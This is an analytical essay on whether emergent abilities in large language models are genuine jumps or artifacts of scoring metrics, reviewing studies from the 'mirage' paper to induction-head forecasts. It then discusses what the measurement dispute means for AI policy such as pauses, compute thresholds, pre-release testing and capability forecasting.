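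The second test used BIG-Bench, where many of the jumps had been reported. If the jumps came from the models, they should appear under any sensible metric. Schaeffer and colleagues screened 39 metrics and found possible jumps under at most five. More than 92% of the jumps in a list that Jason Wei had compiled by hand occurred under two metrics, exact string match and multiple-choice grade. The first gives a point only if the answer matches the target exactly, and the second only if the model gives the correct option the highest probability.

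"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also rescored tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had jumped under the multiple-choice grade metric. It used the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probability a model gives each option and the correct value, which is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so a lower score is better. The jumps disappeared under this metric.

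The 92% is the share of reported jumps that occurred under those two metrics, not the share that vanish under another metric. It would mean little if researchers scored most of the tasks by those two metrics anyway. The screen for jumps was also strict. It divides the full range of a model family's scores by the typical step from one size to the next, and according to the survey, the researchers required a ratio above 100. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a ratio of only 8.5.

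The paper's warning that some jumps may be due to chance is better supported. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics and ten families of models, or about 88,000 combinations. (The paper puts the total at about a million, which seems too high.) Someone who searches that many graphs will find a few jumps even if none is real.

For the third test, the researchers created jumps on purpose in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress a picture and then rebuild it, and found that the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed the same pattern when the researchers gave credit only for getting every character in a set right. These experiments show that a metric can create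 a jump, but not how many of the jumps in language models arose that way. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that they were not claiming language models cannot have such abilities.

### Why all-or-nothing scores still matter

Wei and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2022. They accepted that exact matching "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", but called such metrics "at best an incomplete explanation", since jumps also occurred on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to match. The mirage paper partly answers this with its account of multiple-choice grade, but it does not answer their other point, that how a final answer is scored cannot explain why a model's intermediate steps improve at the point they do.

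In an appendix to their 2023 proposal for testing and licensing models, Anderljung and colleagues gave a more practical reply, which was that people often care about all-or-nothing success. The important measure of a self-driving car is how often it crashes, and a mathematical answer is usually useful only if it is exactly right. In such cases a jump in the score is also a jump in usefulness, even if the underlying skill grew smoothly.

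Anderljung and colleagues also doubted that partial credit would make forecasting easy, because nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit metric will track the result that matters. They asked whether a wrong answer in mathematics is better when it is numerically close or when it comes from a single mistake, such as multiplying instead of dividing. The two choices can lead to different forecasts. The survey makes the same objection to token edit distance. A model that gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000.

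Jason Wei defended the idea of emergence in a 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He wrote that a model asked for 15 + 23 should answer 38, and that giving partial credit for 37 would be arbitrary and unhelpful. He thought a smooth substitute metric would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing score, but he had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

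Wei also answered two complaints about the graphs. Some critics had attributed the jumps to plotting model size on a logarithmic scale, and Wei replied that GPT-3's rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters is still visible on an ordinary scale. Others had argued that the improvement would look continuous if developers trained enough models of intermediate size. Wei thought this reasonable in theory, but noted that the scores below the rise would still be flat, so no one could predict the rise from them.

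The best evidence in Wei's post is a jump that appears even without all-or-nothing scoring, on the task of converting text from the International Phonetic Alphabet, a notation for speech sounds. The loss curve for this task bends abruptly at a certain model size. Some other examples are less convincing. The survey counts translation between French and English as a jump under a continuous metric, based on BLEU, which scores a translation by the runs of words it shares with a reference. But BLEU can fall to zero when no run of four words matches. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, it dropped steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly, for example from 5% to 10%.

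In 2024, Quanta Magazine reported a different objection from Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University. Li considered the abilities "still unpredictable" because the mirage paper does not explain which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. The formula offers a way to forecast a score from the loss on the answer, but only after someone has chosen the task and written the questions.

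### Abilities that appear below a certain loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by their loss in pre-training, the main phase of training on general text, rather than by their size. The researchers, at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens each. They tested copies saved during training on 12 tasks in English and Chinese, and trained 28 smaller models as a further check. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, regardless of their size or how much text they had been trained on.

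Scores on eight of the tasks improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and math word problems in the two languages, the models did no better than chance until their loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues then rescored the exam questions with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score, and the turning point remained.

The Brier score is easy to misread here, because it improved even before the turning point. With four options, a model that always puts all its probability on one at random has an average Brier score of 1.5. A model that gives each option a probability of 25% scores 0.75, though it is no better at picking the right answer. The score can therefore improve just because a model has become less confident in its guesses. Du and colleagues found that the models scored no better than 0.75 before the turning point. The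 same effect might explain some of LaMDA's smooth improvement under the Brier score in the mirage paper.

These results contradict the view that a continuous metric always removes the jump. However, Du and colleagues describe performance that "gradually climbs" once the loss is low enough, which is more a bend in the curve than a jump. Anyone who extrapolated from the flat part of the curve would still be misled, but a developer who tested often would see the climb begin.

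Developers can predict loss, so if they knew that an ability began at a loss of 2.2, they could estimate which future model would have it. But nobody knows where the turning point is until some model has passed it. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to one collection of text and one way of dividing it into tokens, so another developer cannot simply reuse it.

Even within one project, different abilities can appear at different losses. *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) describes small models that learned to recall sequences from earlier in their input. Models of different sizes generally acquired each ability at about the same loss, but one ability appeared at about 0.065 and another at a little over 0.1. Loss can also fail to predict abilities at all. The survey mentions an experiment by Elhady and colleagues (2025) in which two models predicted text equally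 well but had very different abilities after a shift in the kind of data involved.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up to the mirage paper by the same three researchers and others. It studied five families of models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, it measured how closely the model's result tracked training compute at every stage of the scoring.

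Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model gives the right option, out of everything it might write next. This is then divided by the total probability of all the listed options, and the last step checks whether the right option has the highest probability among them. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the initial probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. After the division, this was true of only about 40%, and the final right-or-wrong result was even less correlated with compute. The other benchmarks showed a similar pattern.

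Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how much probability a model gives each wrong option. Suppose a question has four options and a model gives the right one a probability of 0.4. If the other three have 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if a single wrong option has 0.6, it does not. Among models that gave the right option the same probability, the probability on the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude. These variations do not cancel out over many questions, since a shift from one wrong option to another may change the result or make no difference.

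Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with the Brier score did little to restore the link between scores and compute, because the Brier score also depends on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong options. This corrects the message of 2023, since a continuous metric can remove the appearance of a jump without making the result much easier to forecast. The researchers suggested fitting a separate trend to every wrong option on every question, but did not know whether such trends would hold for larger models.

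### Differences between training runs

Developers usually train only one model of each size because large models are expensive. But chance affects every run, since the starting parameters and the order of the training examples are random. A number called the seed fixes these choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models at a range of sizes, using at least 200 seeds for each size.

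In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, models of the same size fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that mostly failed. The share of successful models rose fairly gradually with size, but the most common score jumped from low to high at a certain size.

A jump in a graph with one model per size can therefore be partly luck. Suppose the chance of success at four successive sizes is 10%, 40%, 70% and 95%. A developer who trains one model at each size has a 36% chance of seeing the first success at the second size and a 38% chance of seeing it at the third. The graph will probably show an abrupt rise either way, and another developer repeating the work with new seeds may find the rise at a different size. A good forecast would then give the probability that a model of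 a given size will succeed, and a single failure at a smaller size would be weak evidence about the next model.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues switched to a continuous metric, the highest loss on any token in the answer. They then looked for the same pattern in real language models, using Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. To avoid training these from scratch, they reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values and trained each model again with 80 seeds on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, runs of the smaller model again split into two groups. One group scored close to 0% because its models did not give valid multiple-choice answers, and the other scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The larger model reached about that level or better with every seed. The split in the smaller model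 also appeared in its loss, and was far too clear to be due to chance.

The two groups, then, differed mainly in whether the models had learned the format of the test. A shared skill like this could make scores on a whole benchmark jump at once. A model that hasn't learned the format may know many of the answers and still score nothing, so the jump shows when the test begins to measure the model's knowledge rather than when the model acquires it.

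Luck explains only part of the results in these experiments. On the addition task, highly successful models first appeared quite suddenly, when the networks reached three layers or, in a separate series, two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for learning the task. They were well below the sizes at which most models succeeded, so training many small models could have given an early sign that single runs would probably have missed.

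Averages over many developers' models can hide sharp changes for the same reason that averages over seeds do. The survey reports a 2025 study in which Sun and Wang analysed two collections of public models, one of 1,186 and the other of 4,569, on 12 benchmarks altogether. They found no sharp transition on any benchmark. Yet if each family of models acquired an ability suddenly but at a different size, the average over all the families would still change gradually. The study is good evidence against a single size at which all models gain an ability, but weaker evidence about what one developer will see when scaling up one kind of model.

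### Abrupt changes during training

Some of the clearest evidence of sharp changes comes from within a single training run, where researchers can save many copies of a model and avoid wide gaps in size. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied public models from the Pythia family with 14 to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each size. In one test, the model had to continue a repeated series of numbers with a single token. Because the answer's length L is 1, the formula p^L equals p, so compounding errors cannot create a jump.

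The probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, saved copies were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000. The jump came at different times for different seeds. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, and larger models generally learned it sooner.

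Baherwani and colleagues also found a change in the model's attention heads, the components that control which earlier tokens influence the next prediction. At the time of the jump, several heads went from weighting earlier tokens about equally to concentrating on the ones the task required. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the version saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

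Finding the mechanism and intervening on it is more convincing than any benchmark curve, but these models are tiny by current standards and the tasks are simple. Plotting probability can also hide progress, since a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 halves the loss but looks flat on most graphs. A sudden change during training may not produce a jump between finished models either. If every model above a certain size makes the change early, their final scores may be similar.

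Gu and colleagues (2025), whose results appear in the survey, mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and studied how well models learned the facts in them. They too found that learning changed abruptly with model size, and it also did so with the share of biographies in the text. Both changes were visible in the loss, so an all-or-nothing metric cannot explain them.

Behaviour can also switch back and forth during pre-training. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports repeated switches on a specially designed set of tests. The switches persisted when the researchers measured the difference between the probabilities of right and wrong answers. The same kind of evaluation gave stable results on ten common datasets, so a developer who used only such datasets could have missed the switches.

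### Sharpness and forecasting

The dispute over whether the jumps are really sharp now has a reasonably clear answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how AI models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, which seems right. A flat score on an all-or-nothing metric is poor evidence that a model lacks an ability, but "mirage" is too strong a word for changes that also appear in the loss or in a model's attention heads.

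Nobody has examined most of the jumps reported in 2022 closely enough to say which of these cases they resemble. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking whether a jump survives a different metric, a different subset of the questions and a different prompt, and whether researchers can find a mechanism behind it. The prompt can matter a great deal. According to the survey, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested four families of models on 22 tasks without worked examples in the prompt and found emergent abilities on only two of the tasks. The survey also says that researchers have yet to look for a mechanism behind most of the 137 abilities on Wei's list.

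Forecasting is a separate problem, and at least one abrupt change does follow a regular pattern. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) concerns attention heads that let a model continue a pattern it has already seen in the text. These heads form suddenly, but the researchers found that a simple formula describes when:

U = e^13.54 × B^(−0.47) × C^(−0.59)

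Here U is the number of training updates before the heads appear, B is the number of text passages in each update, and C is the length of a passage in tokens. Doubling B reduces U by about 28%, and doubling C reduces it by about 33%. For 16 passages of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives roughly 3,500 updates, while the average in three runs was about 3,200. Across the settings the researchers repeated with new seeds, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation.

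Induction heads are a favourable case because researchers already knew what to look for and could watch the change happen many times in small models. For an ability that no model has yet shown, they would have to choose the task and a suitable partial-credit metric without knowing whether either was right. It is also easier to find a formula that fits finished runs than one that works on the next model, so the real test is how accurate developers' forecasts have been when made before training.

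## What the measurement dispute changes in the policy arguments

The dispute over scoring reached the US Congress in 2023. On 14 December, the three Democrats and three Republicans who led the House Science Committee and two of its subcommittees wrote to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement standards. They described a finding of emergent capabilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis".

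### The House letter

The letter's footnotes cite the "mirage" paper by Schaeffer and colleagues for the statistical analysis. For the finding it supposedly debunked, they cite "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" (Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), Microsoft's paper on early experiments with GPT-4. But Schaeffer and colleagues had tested the claims of Wei and colleagues, using families of models in a range of sizes.

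Bubeck and colleagues gave an early version of GPT-4 problems in fields such as mathematics, law and medicine, and concluded that it could reasonably count as an early, incomplete form of general intelligence. They did not study how scores rose across a series of model sizes, so their results contained no jump that a different metric could smooth away. Their paper has weaknesses that the mirage paper does not address. For example, outsiders could not repeat the experiments on the same version of the model.

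The mix-up matters because the two papers bear on different policies. Whether GPT-4 is broadly capable affects what a developer should test before releasing it, while abilities that appear abruptly with scale would leave less warning about the next model. A reader who trusted the footnotes might conclude that statisticians had refuted GPT-4's high capability, a claim they had not examined.

CSET repeated the committee's remark in its explainer on emergence, but wrongly reported that the committee had called the paper by Wei and colleagues debunked. That would have been the right paper for the committee to cite, though "debunked" would still have been too strong. CSET pointed out that Schaeffer and colleagues found their smoother metrics only after others had discovered the jumps.

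According to a press release from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), the members who signed the letter wanted NIST's new AI Safety Institute to award research money transparently and insist on scientific quality. They complained that AI safety findings were "often self-referential" and escaped correction by outside experts. They also warned that developing good tests for successive generations of language models could take years. The letter was not an argument against precaution, and the time needed to develop tests is a reason to start early, because a government cannot act on a warning sign until somebody has built the test for it.

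Two months later, Data & Society's *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) cited the letter to support the broader statement that AI safety tools, methods and claims are contested and "lack scientific validity". The institute sensibly wanted NIST to build sounder methods, but the letter is weak evidence about the validity of a whole field because it matched a rebuttal to the wrong paper.

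### The Bath study

A University of Bath press release from August 2024, *AI poses no existential threat to humanity*, went much further. It announced a study by Lu and colleagues, "Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?". In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. The press release called language models "inherently controllable, predictable and safe" and said they were highly unlikely to gain complex reasoning skills. Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a co-author at Bath, added that regulating because of perceived existential threats would be premature.

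When prompts contained no examples, the models, from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families, showed emergent abilities on only two tasks. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* explains that Hindu Knowledge relied on memory and Nonsense Word Grammar on grammar, so neither task required reasoning. Lu and colleagues concluded that in-context learning, memory and skill with language could account for what the models did.

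This is a reasonable account of those models, but it does not support the press release's conclusion. Wei and colleagues found many of their jumps by giving models examples in the prompt, so removing the examples changes the ability under test. If larger models are much better at learning from examples, they can still acquire abilities that smaller ones lack. Explaining how a model performs a task also does not show which tasks the next model will perform.

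A model that needs instructions can still be dangerous. A criminal who wants help breaking into a network can supply instructions and examples, and a program can supply them automatically. The press release acknowledged that people could misuse the technology, but treated this as separate from the question of severe danger. Its evidence is better suited to rebutting stories about machines that teach themselves skills.

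The forecast about reasoning has failed. By early 2026, leading systems had reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Lu and colleagues' results may also no longer apply to newer reasoning models, according to the survey of emergent abilities.

Iryna Gurevych, who led the study at the Technical University of Darmstadt, made a narrower claim in the same press release. She said the results "do not mean that AI is not a threat at all", only that the evidence did not support the emergence of complex thinking linked to particular threats. TU Darmstadt's own announcement, *LLMs* (2024), was headlined "Independent, complex thinking not (yet) possible after all". Unlike the Bath headline, this one allowed for later models with the word "yet".

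The following February, Tayyar Madabushi (2025) kept the stronger conclusion in a policy post, *Large language models are not an existential threat to humanity*. He connected fears about emergence to the call for a six-month pause and wanted governments to concentrate on existing threats such as fake news. He is right that the pause campaign used the language of emergence, though it also gave the slowness of governments as a reason for a pause.

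### How the 2026 International Report words the disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, makes no policy recommendations. It says that particular capabilities "can emerge unpredictably even as overall performance improves steadily". It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and cannot yet tell whether new methods will make them easier to forecast. The report seems right to treat forecasting as the main open question, because a government can prepare for a leap that somebody has predicted.

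The report's example is less apt. Models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step. That jump came from a new way of using the models, so the ability had gone undetected. Better predictions from scale would not have revealed it, but testing more prompting methods might have.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench ineffective measures and waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. They advise policymakers to make contingency plans for several scenarios. They also warn that real-world effects would remain highly uncertain even if benchmark scores were perfectly predictable.

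Some governance research still states the older view more firmly. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares new AI abilities to phase transitions, such as water freezing or boiling, and calls their scope and nature unpredictable. Water is a poor example of unpredictability, because it freezes abruptly but at a known temperature.

### Four cases for policy

An ability may rise sharply or smoothly as models are scaled up, and developers may or may not be able to forecast it. The case for each of five common proposals depends on the combination:

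| | Sharp, not forecastable | Sharp, forecastable | Smooth, not forecastable | Smooth, forecastable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause on larger models | Strongest case | Justified just before the predicted point | Justified when measurements near the danger line | Needs another reason |
| Tests before release | Essential, but may leave no time to prepare | Check the forecast | Give early warning | Check the forecast |
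| Compute threshold | Usable trigger, set by guesswork | Can mark the predicted danger point | Selects models to test | Can follow the forecast |
| Testing intervals | Limit how far a model overshoots | Shortest near the predicted point | Short, in case the pace changes | Can be longer |
| Incident reports | Help mainly with later models | Help mainly with later models | Small harms may precede large ones | Check forecasts against actual harm |

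In all four cases, tests before release also have to look for undetected abilities.

#### Sharp and not forecastable

The argument from capability jumps assumes that training a larger model can produce unknown abilities without warning. The case for a pause is strongest if this is true, but a pause of fixed length only postpones the problem unless researchers use it to improve forecasts or build safeguards.

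Intermediate measures are less reliable than they look. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), says that less predictable progress requires wider safety margins, and that in the extreme case no practical margin would be adequate. The company therefore bases its plan on the assumption of "approximate continuity", that general capabilities will improve fairly smoothly with computation, research effort and data. If that assumption is wrong, the plan is inadequate by its own reasoning. The dispute over jumps therefore matters at least as much to companies that want to keep training models as to campaigners who want them to stop.

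The plan can tolerate jumps that are rare enough to deal with at reasonable expense, confined to narrow abilities, and too small to take a model from complete failure to reliable success. It reports that most known jumps were of no more than 50 percentage points. It identifies only a few in the research on emergence that went from chance to above 90%, such as GPT-3's on a set of math word problems and GPT-4's on a test designed to trip models up. Each of these came with a roughly tenfold or larger increase in compute.

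However, a moderate gain on each step of a task can produce a very large gain on the whole task, just as a moderate gain on each token can for a long answer. If an attack needs ten independent steps and a model's success rate on each rises from 60% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 0.6% to 60%.

Whether this counts as a sharp rise in danger depends on how easily an attacker can try again after failing. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at the 0.6% rate has about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once, so a capability can be dangerous well before it is reliable. If each attempt takes months of laboratory work or risks arrest, reliability matters far more, and the all-or-nothing score is the better guide to danger.

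#### Sharp but forecastable

If developers can forecast a sharp rise, a general pause is excessive. A rule could instead stop training just short of the predicted point until the safeguards are ready. If they forecast that a dangerous ability would appear between 2 × 10²⁶ and 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a cautious regulator would set the limit at the lower figure. In this case alone, a fixed compute threshold could mark a real point of danger, at least until training methods improved.

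Researchers have begun to treat whether a capability jumps sharply and whether the jump can be predicted as separate questions. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) reports that jumps on MMLU and on a test of common sense remain under a probability-based metric, and that the metric policymakers care about may be all-or-nothing anyway. The researchers therefore looked for a way to predict the jumps.

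Wu and Lo (2024), whose work the survey describes, found a possible way to predict jumps. On some tests, larger models at first did worse on hard questions while improving on easy ones, so the total score stayed flat. When the trend on hard questions reversed, the total jumped. Fitting separate curves to easy and hard questions predicted the jump better than fitting a single standard curve to the total. But the method relies on past results to sort the questions by difficulty, which limits its use for an ability no model has yet shown.

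Restricting a model before a sharp rise is also politically difficult. Tests show almost nothing at that stage, so officials would have to act on a forecast they could not confirm by examining current models. A developer with money at stake could reasonably ask how often the forecaster had been right before.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes research on changes inside a model that precede a change in its behaviour. If these proved reliable as signals, regulators could have some warning even while the model's score was flat. For now, researchers often cannot tell which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

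#### Smooth but not forecastable

When an ability grows smoothly but at an unpredictable pace, frequent measurement and an early trigger for action can largely make up for the lack of a reliable forecast. Incident reporting is also most useful in this case, because weak versions of a dangerous ability may cause minor harm before stronger versions cause a disaster.

Smooth growth in a model's underlying skill gives little practical warning unless testers know what to measure. CSET gives the example of a RAND experiment in which groups with and without a language model spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans for biological attacks. The experiment could show whether a current model helped, but CSET doubts that anyone could easily find a continuous measure to predict the scale at which a future model would help significantly.

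Progress in AI hacking ability has been only partly predictable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, mostly of how well models exploit known software flaws. Scores had followed a roughly straight line since early 2025, until Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. A developer who had planned to finish a safeguard by the date the trend implied for that score would have finished about seven months late.

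The same analysis shows why officials should read counts of incidents or flaws with care. A count can jump because more people are using an ability, even if the ability has hardly changed. Serious flaws recorded at 21 organisations were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, just after some of those organisations gained access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from a surge in spending on the search for flaws.

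#### Compute thresholds in every case

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes three places to put a compute threshold. A threshold above the largest existing models covers new capabilities that are hard to predict. A threshold at the level of those models covers the possibility that they are already dangerous. A threshold below that level is the most cautious but may burden developers unnecessarily. Only the first depends on the claim that capabilities are hard to predict. If forecasting improved, a regulator could better justify the exact figure.

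Better forecasts would not stop a compute threshold from becoming less effective. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists several ways around one, including distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger model's outputs. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. Both are problems for a threshold whether abilities jump or grow steadily, so neither side of the measurement dispute can use them as evidence.

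### Smooth progress can still be fast

A smooth curve does not guarantee time to respond. Suppose the length of the hacking tasks a model can complete doubles every four months, which is close to the rates measured recently, and a company releases a model every six months. Each release then improves on the last by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If officials consider ten-hour tasks dangerous, a model that can complete four-hour tasks is well below the threshold, but the next release can complete tasks of more than eleven hours. If each release improves by that ratio, the successor to any model above about 35% of the threshold will cross it, with no release in between to serve as a warning.

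An outside observer who saw only the released models could not tell this growth from a sharp jump. The versions a company saves during development would show the difference. OpenAI's experience with its Astra model fits either description. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at the High level for cybersecurity, but before releasing Astra it said it could not rule out the Critical level. Under the threshold OpenAI had set in advance, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help.

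How early a trigger must be depends on the doubling time d, the time between tests t, and the lead time s, all in months:

trigger = danger line ÷ 2^((t + s)/d)

The formula allows for the worst case, in which a model reaches the trigger just after a test and officials start work on the safeguard only after the next one. For a danger line at ten-hour tasks, it gives:

| Doubling time | Time between tests | Lead time | Trigger |
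|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 6 months | 12 months | 2.1 hours |
| 4 months | 6 months | 12 months | 27 minutes |
| 4 months | 1 month | 12 months | 63 minutes |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3 months | 2.1 hours |

With a four-month doubling time and a year's lead time, officials who test twice a year have to start when models can do only 27-minute tasks. Many people would think that absurdly early, even though the example assumes perfectly smooth progress at a known rate. Testing every month helps, but cutting the lead time to three months helps more. Governments could do that by preparing legal powers and technical safeguards in advance.

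Progress can also speed up in calendar time while remaining smooth in other respects. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* makes no assumption about how fast capabilities will improve from month to month, because AI systems might accelerate AI research. If the doubling time fell from four months to two, the gain over six months would rise from 2.8-fold to eightfold. A schedule based on compute or research effort would adjust to this acceleration better than one based on dates, provided it counted the work done by AI systems.

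Testing each release once is also not enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had completed before, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Testers had already examined an earlier version. A rule that requires tests before release should therefore apply to the version people will use, and require new tests when the developer changes it.

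Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made a related point in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?* He wrote that straight lines on graphs do not rule out huge jumps in practical impact. In his view, the right response depends more on what a model can do and where the trend is heading than on the model's lead over others. That is a good reason not to be reassured when a graph shows no jump.

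### Which arguments weaken

If progress is smooth and forecastable, the claim that no warning is possible is wrong. Governments could still need to act before any harm occurred, but they would have a measured trend and a known lead time to guide them. They could publish the trigger for action, the forecast and their reasoning in advance, and critics could challenge each of them. A precautionary rule based on such a forecast is easier to defend than one based on what nobody can know, and easier to relax if progress slows.

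The 2023 pause letter's argument is much weaker in that case. A developer with good forecasts could answer its complaint that models are unpredictable, but might not meet its demand for confidence that their effects will be positive. Forecasting that a model will be able to hack a power station does not make the model safe. The argument in the Future of Life Institute's companion paper is stronger, because the trigger calculation supports its complaint that governments are slow if lead times stay long.

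If capabilities could be forecast reliably, licensing the training of models would be harder to justify. The case for refusing permission before there is evidence about a model is strongest when that evidence would come too late. A regulator could instead let most training go ahead and intervene only in runs expected to approach a danger threshold. The case for checks on releasing model weights would weaken much less, because nobody can recall published weights.

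Sceptics of precaution also cannot justify delay just by showing that a famous jump came from the scoring. If abilities appear suddenly and nobody can forecast them, waiting for clear evidence of danger means waiting until a dangerous model exists. Waiting can have the same result if abilities improve smoothly but fast. Sceptics would still have to show either that warning signs would appear early enough to put safeguards in place, or that the proposed safeguard is too burdensome for the risk.

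Forecasts held only by developers give governments no warning. Companies see the intermediate versions of their models, know how much compute they plan to use and can run tests months before outsiders can. The argument for requiring them to report internal test results and forecasts to a public body is therefore strong even in the most predictable case. The burden is fairly small for a company that already makes such forecasts, and officials could compare the predictions with what happened.

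## How well capabilities have been forecast

A forecast is a fair test of a method only if someone made it before anyone knew the result. In many papers on forecasting AI, researchers instead set aside the scores of some existing models, fit a curve to the rest and check how well it predicts the scores they set aside. This is useful, but it is an easier test because the researchers usually know roughly how well the larger models performed and can try several curves before publishing one.

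Forecasters have mostly extrapolated from small models to a larger one, extended a trend across released models, or asked people for their judgement. They can be wrong about a test score, about a date, or about how much harm a capability will do. Errors in scores and dates are often the same mistake in different units. If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every d months, a forecast that is too low by a factor of f is also late by

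d × log₂ f

months. If d is four, someone who predicts half the true length is four months late, which sounds much less serious. No such formula converts either error into an error about harm.

### Extrapolating from smaller models

OpenAI made the best-known forecast of this kind in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Before GPT-4 had finished training, the company's researchers wrote down how well it would do on part of HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. They used only models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and assumed that

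−average of log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The pass rate is a model's chance of solving a given problem, C is training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. Taking the logarithm turns an all-or-nothing score into a quantity that improves steadily. If the left-hand side falls from 2 to 0.5, a typical pass rate rises from 14% to 61%.

The predictions were close for most of the problems, but OpenAI had made the task easier by leaving out the 15 that the small models found hardest, presumably because they solved those too rarely to give a pass rate worth extrapolating. The argument from capability jumps is about such problems. OpenAI sorted the rest into six groups by how hard the small models found them, and GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Larger models had also been getting worse on Hindsight Neglect, which tests whether a model judges a bet by its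 odds rather than its outcome. GPT-4 reversed that trend, so extrapolating from earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

Snell and colleagues (2024) studied the case OpenAI left out, where small models score no better than chance. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, they trained small models further on a task and found that scores then began to rise at a smaller scale. The more examples they used, the smaller that scale was. They fitted a formula to this shift and extrapolated it to almost no extra training to estimate where ordinary models would begin to improve. On four benchmarks, the method could in some cases predict whether models with up to four times the compute would have the ability.

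Training compute has grown tenfold every 1.2 years since 2017, according to Kearns (2025) in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. At that pace, a fourfold increase in compute takes about nine months, while the thousandfold gap in OpenAI's forecast represents more than three and a half years of growth. Nine months' notice of a dangerous ability would still be valuable. But Snell and colleagues tested the method on models that already existed, and someone using it to make a real forecast would first have to know which task to train on.

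Task scores may follow a simple curve in only a minority of cases. Lourie and colleagues (2025) reexamined published data in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found predictable scaling only 39% of the time. In the remaining cases, scores were noisy, fell with scale, jumped or showed no trend. They found that apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using a different text to measure loss, could change the pattern completely. The 39% is how often a simple curve fits, not how often forecasts succeed, and a better method might predict scores on some of the other tasks.

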